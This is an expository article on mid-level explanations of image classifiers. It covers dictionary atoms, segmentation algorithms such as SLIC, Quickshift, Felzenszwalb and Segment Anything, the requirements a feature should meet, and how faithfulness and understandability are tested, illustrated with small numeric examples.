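# Explaining image classifiers with mid-level features: segmentation, dictionary learning and how to test the result

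## What a mid-level explanation is and how one is made

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of what it shows. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers inside the network until it labels example pictures correctly, rather than writing its rules by hand. The finished network gives answers without reasons that a person could read. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to supply those reasons afterwards. A mid-level explanation does this by picking out the parts of the picture that led the network to its answer. These parts are larger than a pixel and smaller than the whole picture, such as an ear or a sleeve.

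Explaining a classifier's decisions has practical uses. *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical system that reads scans. An explanation could expose an artefact or a bias in the training pictures, and it could give a doctor grounds for prescribing the treatment that follows from the diagnosis. The paper comes from a small group at the University of Naples Federico II that developed mid-level explanations in a series of papers between 2019 and 2022. The group uses the term "middle-level" instead of "mid-level".

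### Three answers to one question

The group's standard example is a photograph that a classifier has labelled "fox". A user wants to know why.

One way to explain a classifier's label is with a heat map, which colours each pixel according to how much it contributed. Layer-wise relevance propagation makes such maps by passing the network's output backwards through its layers until every pixel has a share of it. The Naples group calls this kind of explanation low-level because its units are pixels, the smallest pieces of the input.

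Another answer is to show a prototype. The program displays a typical fox, and the user is meant to see that the photograph resembles it. A common way to make a prototype is to search for the input that maximizes the network's "fox" output. This is a high-level explanation because its unit is the whole animal.

The mid-level answer is a short list of parts that are in the photograph, say the tail, the ears and the nose.

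The complaint against heat maps and prototypes is that both leave the interpreting to the user. With a heat map, the user sees scattered red dots near the top of the head and has to work out that they form an ear. With a prototype, the user sees a whole fox and has to decide which of its parts matter, then find the matching parts in the photograph. People think about animals in terms of parts such as ears and tails, so an explanation that lists those parts saves the user this work.

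This argument is about who does the interpreting. The group supports it with worked examples but no user trial, and concedes that people may differ in what they find understandable. Users still have some interpreting to do. For example, a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the pointed shape, the reddish fur or the sharp edge against the snow.

Parts have two other advantages. An explanation can use just a few of them, and Apicella and colleagues hold, following work in the social sciences, that people want explanations with few elements. Parts also help answer questions like "why this and not that?". Suppose a classifier labels a picture "T-shirt" and the user asks why not "jumper". The natural answer is that the garment has short sleeves, while a jumper would have long ones. A missing sleeve is hard to show on a heat map, which can only colour the pixels that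 are there.

### Scores, relevance and two ways of sorting the methods

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. From this list it computes an output score for each class it knows, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many classifiers scale the scores so that they can be read as probabilities, such as 0.90 for "fox" and 0.06 for "cat". An explanation concerns one of these scores. The relevance of a pixel or feature is how much it contributed to that score, and a negative relevance means it counted against the class.

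A local explanation accounts for a classifier's output on one input, such as why it labelled a particular photograph "fox". A global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour as a whole or on an entire class, such as what it generally relies on to recognise foxes. The two can differ, since a network that relies on ears in most fox pictures may have labelled one particular picture by its background. The Naples methods all give local explanations.

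The methods also differ in the access they need. White-box methods use the network's inner workings, while model-agnostic methods only feed it inputs and record the outputs. LIME, a widely used model-agnostic method, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one picture.

The Naples group has argued both for and against treating the classifier as a black box. Its dictionary paper of July 2020 presented this as an advantage, because a method that doesn't use a classifier's internals is easy to apply to other classifiers. A few months later, in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020) called it a defect of LIME and of the group's own earlier method. They argued that inputs and outputs alone don't give enough information about the causal path that produced a particular answer. In their example,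 a background detail from the training images determines the label, while the network's behaviour on similar pictures points to another cause. The two papers differ on whether a classifier's answers to similar pictures are good evidence about its answer to the one being explained.

The dictionary paper by Apicella and colleagues distinguishes an Oracle (the classifier), an Interrogator (the person who wants an explanation) and a Mediator (the program that produces one). The Mediator is a separate system from the Oracle, whether or not it has access to the Oracle's internals, so its explanations are hypotheses about the classifier and can be wrong.

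### From pixels to parts and back

An image classifier takes pixels as input, not parts such as ears, so explaining its output in terms of parts requires a way to convert pixels into parts and parts into pixels. An encoder takes a picture and returns a code, which is a list of numbers that measure how much of each feature the picture contains. A decoder takes a code and returns a picture. *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2022) places the decoder in front of the classifier, so that the combined system takes a code and returns class scores. The question of which parts mattered then becomes which entries of the code mattered, and it has the same form as the question of which pixels mattered.

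The two main ways to get the features are to divide the picture into regions and to use a dictionary. A four-pixel picture with brightness values 9, 7, 0 and 2 can show the difference.

A region is a connected or similar-looking group of pixels returned by a segmentation algorithm, that is, an algorithm that divides a picture into pieces. Suppose the algorithm puts the first two pixels in one region and the last two in another. Each region can be written as a copy of the picture with everything outside it set to zero:

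(9, 7, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2).

The decoder multiplies each region by its entry in the code and adds up the results. To get the original picture back, both entries must be 1, so the code is (1, 1). When the features are regions, the code consists of ones for every picture, and the regions change from picture to picture.

A dictionary is a fixed set of patterns, called atoms, which an algorithm has learned beforehand from many pictures. Suppose it contains the two atoms (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). No combination of them gives exactly 9, 7, 0, 2. The closest one takes the first atom 8 times and the second once, which gives

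8 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 1) = (8, 8, 1, 1).

The code is (8, 1). What remains after subtracting this reconstruction from the picture is the residual, here (1, −1, −1, 1), and its squared length, 4, is the reconstruction error. In general form,

**x** = V**u** + **r**,

where **x** is the picture, the columns of V are the atoms, **u** is the code and **r** is the residual. Regions fit the same formula, with the regions as the columns of V, ones in the code and no residual.

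Each choice has a drawback. Regions rebuild the picture exactly, but every picture gets its own set, so a patch from one fox photograph has no fixed counterpart in the next. The dictionary paper objects that this makes LIME's explanations, which use regions, hard to compare across pictures. Atoms are the same for all pictures, so comparison is easy, but they don't include the residual. If the classifier responded to something there, no list of atoms will show it.

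The decoder can be a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and Apicella and colleagues also use one in the 2022 paper. An entry of the code can then stand for a property of the whole object, such as its shape or the angle of view, which can't be isolated as a region of the image.

### The procedure in four steps

Making a mid-level explanation, and finding out whether it is any good, takes four steps.

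1. Extract the features. For the fox, an algorithm divides the photograph into regions, or an encoder works out how much of each atom the photograph contains.
2. Score them for one output. Each feature receives a relevance for the score "fox", either from a calculation that runs back through the network and the decoder or from the network's answers to altered pictures.
3. Show a few. The user sees only the features with the highest relevance. The figures in the Naples papers display between two and five.
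4. Test them. If the tail and the ears really drove the decision, the "fox" score should drop when an experimenter removes them from the picture. Whether users understand the classifier better after seeing the explanation is a separate matter, and it needs an experiment with people.

Distinguishing the steps is useful because faults in different steps can look the same to the user. Suppose an explanation of the fox photograph leaves out the tail. The classifier may have ignored the tail, but the segmentation algorithm may also have merged it with the bushes behind it, the scoring method may have given it too low a relevance, or it may have ranked sixth when only five features were displayed. The omission reflects the classifier's behavior only in the first case.

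The Naples methods extract features without taking the classifier into account. Apicella and colleagues defend this in the 2022 paper by arguing that taking features from the network under examination would be circular, because the terms of the explanation would depend on the thing it is supposed to explain. But independent extraction also has a drawback, since a division of the image that makes sense to a person may not match any distinction the network makes. Even perfect scoring can then only spread the actual basis for the network's output over parts that fit it badly.

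### Where the term comes from

Researchers divided computer vision into three levels long before anyone used those levels to explain a neural network. Howe (1988), in *AI-1 Vision Notes 1987/88*, University of Edinburgh teaching notes that go back to 1984, divides the subject into low-level, intermediate-level and high-level analysis. Ren and Malik (2003), in *Learning a Classification Model for Segmentation*, split each picture into many small regions, which they called superpixels, before grouping them into larger segments.

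Around 2010, "mid-level features" came to refer to a particular method. *Learning Mid-Level Features and Modeling Neuron Selectivity for Image Classification* (Kong, Jiang and Yang, 2014) credits the concept to *Learning Mid-Level Features for Recognition* (Boureau, Bach and colleagues, 2010). At that time, recognition systems usually began with hand-designed low-level descriptors such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges within a small patch. The mid-level stage combined these descriptors into something richer. Boureau's doctoral thesis, *Learning Hierarchical Feature Extractors For Image Recognition* (2012), describes this stage as alternating between two operations, coding and pooling. Coding compares the input with a collection of reference patterns, and pooling summarises the resulting codes over an area of the picture. Sparse coding, which did best in her comparisons, writes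 the input as a weighted sum of a few patterns, the same idea as the dictionary above.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches* (Singh, Gupta and Efros, 2012) gives a broader account, which places visual features on two scales, size and meaning. Size runs from the single pixel, which carries too little information, to the whole image, which would require an enormous number of examples to cover every possible arrangement of objects. Meaning runs from raw appearance to named things. Named things can make poor features. For example, "wall" is a clear category, but walls are mostly plain and give a detector little visual detail to detect. Singh and colleagues wanted patches that occur often in the visual world yet differ from the rest of it, whether or not a person could name them.

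All this work aimed at better recognition, and a feature was good if it helped the computer tell one kind of picture from another. The Naples group adopted the term and some of the techniques for explanation, where a feature has to mean something to the person reading it. For Boureau and her contemporaries, the low level meant edge descriptors, while in the literature on explanation it usually means pixels.

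### Features and concepts

Related research explains networks using concepts. A concept is a direction or cluster in a layer's activations (the numbers an inner layer computes for a given input) that recurs across many images. For example, "pointed ear" might be a concept if the activations shift in the same way whenever an image contains one. A mid-level feature is instead a part or property of a single input, such as the two ears in a particular photograph.

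Most concept methods are global and describe how a network treats a whole class. Some also explain single pictures, but according to the 2022 Naples paper, the concepts they use "do not necessarily belong to the input". This is the same problem as with prototypes, on a smaller scale, because a user who is shown other animals' ears as the explanation for this fox still has to find the corresponding place in the photograph.

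Regions meet that standard better than atoms do. A region consists of pixels from the photograph, so it is fully part of the input. An atom is learned from a collection of other pictures and, like a concept, recurs across many of them. Only its weight in the code connects it to the photograph of the fox, and the residual measures how much of that photograph the atoms together fail to reproduce.

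## What to require of a mid-level feature

There are endless ways to break a picture into parts, and most of them would give a user nothing to recognise. In the 2020 dictionary paper, Apicella and colleagues set four requirements for a dictionary that is to serve explanations:

1. It rebuilds pictures with a low reconstruction error.
2. It needs only a few atoms for each picture.
3. Each atom covers a small area.
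4. The atoms differ from each other as much as possible.

The Naples papers rely on four requirements that are not on this list. Parts should add up without cancelling each other, the explanation should be short, features should be comparable across pictures, and they should belong to the picture being explained.

### Low reconstruction error

If the reconstruction error is high, the explanation applies to an altered image rather than the one the classifier received, and the classifier may well label the two images differently.

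A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the atoms capture what the classifier responded to. The four-pixel picture (9, 7, 0, 2) had the reconstruction (8, 8, 1, 1), with a squared error of 4, only 3 per cent of the picture's squared length of 134. If a classifier decides by how much brighter the first pixel is than the second, the reconstruction loses everything the decision was based on, because that difference is 2 in the original and 0 in the reconstruction.

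*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that when a classifier works through learned concepts, those concepts must both represent the input accurately and be useful for the task. The second requirement is usually called completeness, and *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a score for it.

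### Few atoms, each covering a small area

A code with few non-zero entries gives the user a short list of atoms. If twenty atoms each contribute 5 per cent of a picture, a display of five shows only a quarter of it, and there is no reason to choose those five over any others. The Naples group had this problem when it tried a dictionary with very little sparsity. No weight stood out, so it was hard to choose atoms for the explanation.

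Small dictionary atoms show the user parts of an object, while large ones amount to faint prototypes. Even a dictionary selected for its sparsity can contain such prototypes. In one such dictionary, the atoms with the largest weights for a picture labelled "sneaker" by the classifier showed the shape of a shoe. This is close to explaining the label by saying that the object looks like a shoe.

The learning algorithm keeps atoms small by pushing most of their pixels to zero, but this doesn't keep the remaining pixels next to each other. If it pushes too hard, an atom can turn into what Apicella and colleagues call "a cloud of points", which is sparse but unrecognisable to a person.

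### Atoms that differ from each other

Duplicate atoms can reverse the ranking of the parts. Suppose a dictionary contains two nearly identical atoms for a fox's ears. The scoring method gives each a relevance of 0.30 for "fox" and gives the single tail atom 0.40. The tail ranks first, although the ears together contributed 0.60. A user who sees only the top feature will think the tail mattered most, and one who sees the top two will get the tail and one ear atom, with no sign that the ears contributed twice the number shown.

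Apicella and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that near-duplicate atoms can split relevance between them, and they remove near-duplicates by clustering the atoms after learning them. Regions don't overlap, so one region can't duplicate another, but a segmentation algorithm that cuts a tail into two pieces also splits the tail's relevance.

Clustering doesn't catch every redundancy. *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2019) also considers atoms that are combinations of other atoms. In a dictionary with the atoms (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), no two are close copies, but the third is the sum of the first two. The picture (5, 5, 5, 5) then has several exact codes, including (5, 5, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 3), and each would give the user a different explanation. The classifier's output can't show which one is right,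 because the input is the same picture in every case. A preference for few atoms selects (0, 0, 5), which gives the least detailed explanation.

One way to avoid misleading rankings is to look for sets of features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of minimal set, meaning a set with no superfluous members. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's behaviour when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the behaviour. If either of the two ear atoms is enough to keep the label "fox", an abductive explanation needs only one of them. Erasing only one would leave the other in place, so a contrastive explanation has to include both, which would expose the duplicate.

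### Parts that only add up

The Naples dictionaries have no negative numbers in their atoms or weights, so any atom with a weight above zero is part of the reconstruction. This isn't always true if atoms can be subtracted. The picture (0, 0, 1, 1) equals (1, 1, 1, 1) minus (1, 1, 0, 0), so its code can include an atom that covers exactly the two dark pixels. The explanation would then list a part that isn't in the picture.

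Ruling out subtraction reduces accuracy somewhat. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) found that a method with subtraction rebuilt network activations slightly better than one without it.

This requirement concerns only how parts make up the picture, so a part can affect the class score in any way. For example, a collar around the animal's neck adds pixels to the picture but may lower the score for "fox".

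### Features that carry over to other pictures

With a shared dictionary, a user can count how often the ear atom appears in the explanations for a thousand fox photographs, which regions alone don't allow.

A dictionary can also fail this requirement if it covers only one class. Apicella and colleagues (2019) used a separate dictionary for each class of clothing picture, so the explanations for a shirt and a sandal did not draw on a common set of features. *FaCT* (2025) presents a classifier that shares concepts across classes, so one "wheel" concept can apply to several kinds of vehicle.

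A program can make regions comparable by grouping similar ones from many pictures. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) did this with a method called ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They required concepts to be meaningful to people, important for the network's prediction, and coherent, meaning that examples of one concept should look alike and differ from examples of other concepts.

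### What people accept as an explanation

The case for short explanations rests largely on research into how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Two of his main findings, that explanations are selective and that they are contrastive, apply directly to mid-level features.

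Miller calls explanations selective because people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many. In one experiment, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate causes.

Weak reasons can also do harm. In another experiment, participants predicted a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. When they were also given irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme, apparently because they assumed the extra facts mattered. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told them the facts had been picked at random. People who see a program display five features may likewise assume that all five are important, so a weak fifth feature may make the first look less decisive.

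However, people's preference for simple explanations doesn't make those explanations true. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave participants data showing that a combination of causes was more likely than a single cause. Many still chose the single cause, and the combination had to be much more likely before people switched to it. A short explanation may therefore convince users even when a longer one would be more accurate.

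Miller describes explanations as contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. In his example, a program classifies pictures of arthropods. If it labels a picture "spider" when the user expected "beetle", the useful answer is that the animal has eight legs instead of six. If it labels a picture "fly" when the user expected "beetle", the useful answer is the number of eyes, since flies and beetles both have six legs.

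The choice of foil can change the ranking of features. Suppose the fur in a photograph contributes 0.50 to the score for "fox" and 0.50 to the score for "dog", while the tail contributes 0.30 to "fox" and 0.05 to "dog". The fur is the top answer to "why fox?", but the tail is the answer to "why fox and not dog?" because the fur adds the same amount to both scores.

Even without an explicit foil, people tend to leave out causes that are always present. Miller cites the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which people explain by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary. Selecting the features with the highest relevance doesn't exclude such causes, so the resulting list is as short as people like but may consist of features they would have taken for granted.

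*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive and thought that traditional theories could handle those that are. Contrast still matters in practice for mid-level features, since users do ask "why not a jumper?" whether or not every explanation has that form.

### Where the requirements conflict

No dictionary can meet all these requirements fully. Using fewer atoms raises the reconstruction error. If the code for (9, 7, 0, 2) can use only the atom (1, 1, 0, 0), the best reconstruction is (8, 8, 0, 0), and the squared error rises from 4 to 6.

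Small atoms also make it harder to keep codes short. If each atom covers a fiftieth of the picture, covering the whole picture takes at least fifty. In 2019 the Naples group found that requiring both the atoms and the codes to be sparse produced poor atoms for its clothing pictures, so it imposed only one requirement at a time. The 2020 list nevertheless includes both requirements. Removing similar atoms also leaves the dictionary with fewer patterns for rebuilding fine differences.

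Contrastive explanations are hard to reconcile with the requirement that features belong to the picture, because they may need to show something the picture lacks. To explain why a T-shirt was not classified as a jumper, the 2020 method displays an atom with long sleeves, which no region of the photograph could show. Atoms are therefore better suited than regions to showing what is missing, although regions are better for showing what the picture contains.

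There is also some evidence of a conflict between making an explanation understandable and making it faithful to what determined the output. *UFO* (2023) describes a method for adjusting both properties. For three scene classifiers, the researchers compared the ten most important concepts for each scene under six combinations of settings and found very little overlap. At the higher of two faithfulness settings, the more understandable explanations used larger and more common concepts. So two explanations of the same classifier can name different concepts because researchers balanced the two properties differently.

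Theory offers little help in choosing that balance. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a work of philosophy, mentions a suggestion that no particular weighting of the virtues of explanations is privileged. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, proposes a partial order for its seven requirements and treats efficiency as a bonus, but says the seven can't always be separated. Apicella and colleagues (2022) avoid a fixed balance by offering several kinds of feature, with the long-term aim of letting users choose the kinds that suit their knowledge and goals.

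### Should features be independent of the classifier?

The Naples group criticises methods like ACE as circular because they use the network's own activations to form concepts. Suppose a program clusters image patches by these activations, and one cluster mixes foxes' ears with pine cones. A person wouldn't recognise the cluster as one thing, so it is a bad feature if features have to be understandable. A method that didn't use the activations would list ears and cones separately. Its explanation would be easier to read, but it would hide the fact that the network treats the two alike.

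The reply to the Naples group is that a feature can't explain a decision if the network doesn't use it. *FACE* (2025) calls an explanation faithful only if the model uses the concepts the explanation highlights, and warns that human intuition is often a poor guide to this. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey.

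This example doesn't count against independent features, though, because a jersey is a visible object that an ordinary segmentation algorithm could also have found. ACE segments the images without the classifier and uses the activations only to group the segments. The reply is stronger when the network relies on something that matches no familiar part. *FaCT* points out that a model's concepts may not correspond to the object parts that people label.

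The charge of circularity seems weaker than the group claims. A circular explanation could never be wrong, but an experimenter can show that one based on activations is wrong by removing the concept and finding that the output stays the same. But taking concepts from the network doesn't make them faithful. According to *FaCT*, the concepts that earlier methods extract from activations play no direct part in the prediction, so their importance has to be estimated. *FaCT* proposes a network that computes its predictions through the concepts, which doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing classifier.

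Independence from the classifier is a matter of degree. In the 2020 paper, Apicella and colleagues accept that the pictures used to learn a dictionary should generally overlap with those used to train the classifier. Independence provides a vocabulary that doesn't change with the network, so a user can compare two classifiers in the same terms, but only a test can show whether those terms fit either classifier.

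### No standard test of understandability

These requirements are supposed to produce features that people understand, but none of them measures understanding. Apicella and colleagues admit that there is no standard criterion for whether people can understand an atom, and say that other explanation methods have the same limitation. Sparsity and additivity serve as substitutes because they can be calculated.

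Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept meaningful if different people associate similar, though not necessarily identical, meanings with it. An experimenter can check this by asking people to name the concept and counting how many choose the same word. The check requires a new group of participants for every set of concepts.

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead proposes an automatic measure, which estimates a concept's readability from the coherence of the patterns that activate it most strongly. The evaluation of one such score covered only 200 concepts, at about a dollar each. Coherence also differs slightly from meaning, since similar patches may show nothing a person could name, and the paper leaves meaningfulness to later research.

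Another option is to start from concepts that people have already named. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed vocabulary of such concepts to explain classifiers of celebrity portraits, so users don't have to guess what a feature stands for. However, such an explanation can only reveal concepts that somebody thought to include, a drawback that Ghorbani and colleagues had pointed out in earlier methods.

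## Dividing an image into regions

Most segmentation algorithms need only the image, with no training images or access to the classifier, which makes regions the easiest mid-level features to extract. But changing only the segmentation algorithm can change an explanation a great deal.

### A partition as a sum of masked copies

A partition of a picture is a set of regions such that every pixel belongs to exactly one of them. In their 2020 paper on computing relevance, Apicella and colleagues describe each region by a mask, a list with a 1 for every pixel inside the region and a 0 for every pixel outside it. Multiplying the picture by a mask, pixel by pixel, gives a masked copy. Each pixel survives in exactly one copy, so the copies add up to the picture:

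**x** = **v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₘ

The masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), for example, split the four-pixel picture **x** = (3, 1, 2, 4) into

**v**₁ = (3, 1, 0, 0) and **v**₂ = (0, 0, 2, 4),

each with a coefficient of 1.

Regions can sum exactly to the picture without being sensible. The copies (3, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 4) also add up to the picture, although each combines pixels that don't touch. Every partition has zero reconstruction error, so we can't use that error to choose between them.

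In this formula, removing a region means changing its coefficient from 1 to 0, which turns the region black if zero stands for black. If a region is already black, its values are all zero, so changing its coefficient doesn't change the picture. An explanation built this way therefore can't show that a classifier responded to a fox's black nose. Other methods fill removed regions with a different colour, such as the picture's average colour, but Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) warn in *Beyond Pixels* that any fixed replacement value can bias the results.

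### Grouping pixels by colour

Three widely used algorithms are Quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's graph method. All of them group neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

**Quickshift** treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for its position and three for its colour. It then works as follows:

1. For each pixel, it measures how many other pixels lie close by in this five-dimensional space. A pixel in the middle of an evenly coloured patch gets a high density, and a pixel on an edge gets a low one.
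2. It links each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density. Following the links from any pixel leads to a local peak.
3. It cuts every link longer than a set maximum. The pixels whose links still lead to the same peak form a region.

Quickshift's two main settings are the kernel size, which determines how far away a pixel can be and still add to the density, and the maximum length of a link. Raising either one gives fewer and larger regions, but neither sets the exact number, so users have to find suitable values by trial. Quickshift is also slow. In experiments by Knab and colleagues, a LIME explanation took about 29 seconds with Quickshift and 16 with SLIC. Apicella and colleagues used Quickshift in 2020, following LIME.

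**SLIC** (simple linear iterative clustering) lets the user ask for a number of regions, K. Cao, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model in Image Classification problem*, set out its steps:

1. Place K centres on a regular grid. If the picture has N pixels, the spacing is S = √(N/K).
2. Move each centre to the spot in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that it doesn't start on an edge.
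3. Assign each pixel to the nearest centre, using the distance D = d_colour + (m/S) × d_position.
4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeat the assignment until nothing changes.
5. Attach any stray fragments to the largest neighbouring region.

If a 224 by 224 pixel image is divided into 49 regions, the centres start 32 pixels apart. With the default m = 10, a distance of 32 pixels counts as much as a colour difference of 10. A higher m gives compact, almost square regions, and a lower m gives regions that follow the colours more closely.

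SLIC does badly on large plain areas because its cluster centres start on a grid regardless of what the image contains. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows a photograph of a ship in which SLIC cuts the water into a grid. SLIC also tends to make regions of similar size, which doesn't suit small features such as an eye or large ones such as the sky.

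**Felzenszwalb's method** treats pixels as the nodes of a graph. An edge joins each pixel to its neighbours, and the weight of the edge is the difference in colour. At the start every pixel is its own region. The algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest and merges the regions A and B at the two ends if the difference is no greater than the smaller of

Int(A) + k/|A| and Int(B) + k/|B|.

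Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, and Int(A) is the largest difference at which the algorithm has merged regions to build A, or 0 for a single pixel. Increasing the setting k, called the scale, makes merging easier, especially for small regions. Finally, the algorithm merges any remaining regions smaller than a second setting, the minimum size.

The neighbouring differences in (3, 1, 2, 4) are 2, 1 and 2. With k = 1, the algorithm merges the middle two pixels, because their difference of 1 is within the limit of 0 + 1. The outer pixels stay separate because a difference of 2 is too large, which leaves three regions. With k = 2, the limit for adding an outer pixel rises to 2, and all four pixels become one region. No value of k gives two regions. Boubekki and colleagues complain that users also have little control over the number and size of regions in real pictures. They also found that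 the method produced many regions in the background and in irrelevant details, such as the handle of a car door.

All three algorithms compare colours without any information about objects. If a fox with a white-tipped tail stands in snow, they may well separate the tip from the tail and join it to the snow. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that a single superpixel can contain parts of different objects. The paper also found LIME's explanations particularly sensitive to small disturbances in the picture, such as added noise, and attributes this to the automatic choice of superpixels. It proposes letting an expert draw or correct the regions by hand. This worked better than automatic segmentation for features that were noisy or partly covered, but an expert has to work on every picture.

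### Regions within regions

A single partition limits the explanation to one level of detail. In a photo of a bird, large regions show that the head mattered but not which part of it, while small ones may show the beak without indicating that it belongs to the head.

Hierarchical segmentation produces several partitions of the same image, from coarse to fine. *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, a 2021 workshop paper by Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, requires the segmentation to satisfy two conditions. Under the causality principle, a contour present at one scale must also be present at every finer scale. Under the location principle, contours must stay in place as the number of regions falls. Running SLIC twice, with 10 regions and then with 50, generally violates both, because the second run computes its boundaries independently of the first.

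If the conditions hold, every coarse region is a sum of finer ones. For region i at level k,

**v**ᵢᵏ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ **v**ⱼᵏ⁺¹,

where αᵢⱼ is 1 if the finer region j lies inside region i and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the coarse level of the four-pixel picture consists of (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4), and the finer level splits only the second region, into (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). The weights are then

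- (1, 0, 0) for the first coarse region
- (0, 1, 1) for the second.

These rows can be the weights of a neural network layer with two inputs and three outputs. A second layer, also with weights of 0 and 1, maps the three fine regions to the four pixels, and a last layer multiplies each pixel by its brightness. If the input is (1, 1), the layers give (1, 1, 1), then (1, 1, 1, 1) and finally (3, 1, 2, 4), the whole picture. If the input is (1, 0), they give (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 0, 0) and finally (3, 1, 0, 0). This network is a decoder that needs no training because the segmentation supplies all its weights. When it is placed in front of the classifier, one backward calculation gives relevance scores for the regions at every level.

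In the 2021 paper, this method explained why a network labelled a photograph "bald eagle". At the coarse level, the head was the most relevant region, and at the finer level, the plumage of the head and the beak contributed most. For a flamingo, the body came first at the coarse level, and the finer level picked out the S-shaped neck. The sky came second, which suggests that the network relied partly on the background, and a user might want to investigate this.

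Apicella and colleagues (2022) also use the hierarchy to explain mistakes. In one example, a network labelled a dog of another breed "poodle", and the explanation highlighted a wig the dog was wearing.

The same paper compared the hierarchy with a single partition by replacing regions with random noise in order of relevance and averaging the drop in the class score. On 100 photographs of animals and vehicles from the STL-10 collection, the drop was 0.732 for the hierarchy and 0.598 for the single partition. On 50 photographs of faces, the drops were 0.661 and 0.571. The hierarchical version removed regions from its finest level, so part of the difference may come from the size of the regions removed rather than from a better ranking.

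### Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which researchers at Meta released in 2023, is a neural network that outlines whatever a user indicates with a point, a box or text. Because it learned from example outlines in a large collection of images, it can keep a tail and its white tip together even though their colours differ.

*VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) uses SAM after the scoring step. It uses Shapley values to find the point in the image most relevant to the label, then gives that point to SAM as a prompt. SAM returns three candidate outlines with confidence scores, and *VALE* keeps the highest-scoring one. The result is easy to read but can overstate what the classifier used. For example, if the most relevant point is on a fox's ear and the highest-scoring outline covers the whole fox, the explanation shows the whole fox.

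Knab and colleagues instead use SAM to make the regions before scoring. Their method, DSEG-LIME, replaces only the segmentation step in LIME. It prompts SAM with a 32 × 32 grid of points, and SAM outlines something at each point. These outlines don't form a partition, because some overlap, as when a person's outline contains the outline of their clothing, and some pixels lie outside every outline. Overlaps break the formula for masked copies. For example, the regions (3, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4) add up to (3, 1, 4, 4) rather than to the picture, because the third pixel is counted twice.

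To turn the outlines into a partition, DSEG-LIME first discards segments smaller than 500 pixels. It then arranges the rest in a tree, placing B under A if a large enough fraction of B, |A ∩ B| / |B|, lies inside A, and uses only the segments at the top. Finally, it assigns each leftover area to the nearest segment. For more detail, a user can have the program split the most relevant segments into their parts and score again, for instance by dividing a car into doors and windscreen. This resembles the Naples hierarchy, but the parts SAM finds may not cover the whole segment, so the program has to fill the gaps at each level.

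The method also works with other segmentation networks. Knab and colleagues ran it with SAM 2, a 2024 successor that handles video as well as images, and with the object detector DETR. They concede that the method may do worse than traditional algorithms when identifying the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge. Using SAM also adds a second neural network to the explanation. SAM's training determines what it segments as an object, and those segments may not match the distinctions the classifier makes.

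### Regions from the classifier's own activations

Boubekki and colleagues use the classifier's own activations to find the regions, in a method called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS). The program feeds the picture to the classifier and records the activations at several depths. Deeper layers have a lower resolution, so the program enlarges each layer's activations to the size of the picture. Every pixel then has a list of numbers that describes how the network represents that spot. The program rescales these lists so that no layer dominates, then groups the pixels with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, into a number of clusters chosen by the user. Each connected piece of a cluster is a region.

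With only the first recorded layer, the regions closely follow edges and changes in brightness. Deeper layers produce simpler regions that group pixels by what they show. In a photograph of a monkey, its white tail and the white fur on its back belonged to the same cluster.

One of the pictures shows a person beside a car. With five clusters, the regions that cover her also include the wheels. Boubekki and colleagues read this as a sign that the network doesn't treat her as relevant, which would make sense because STL-10 has no class for people. But she gets her own region when the user asks for ten clusters or includes shallower layers. The regions depend on these settings as well as on the network, so a missing region is weak evidence that the network ignored something.

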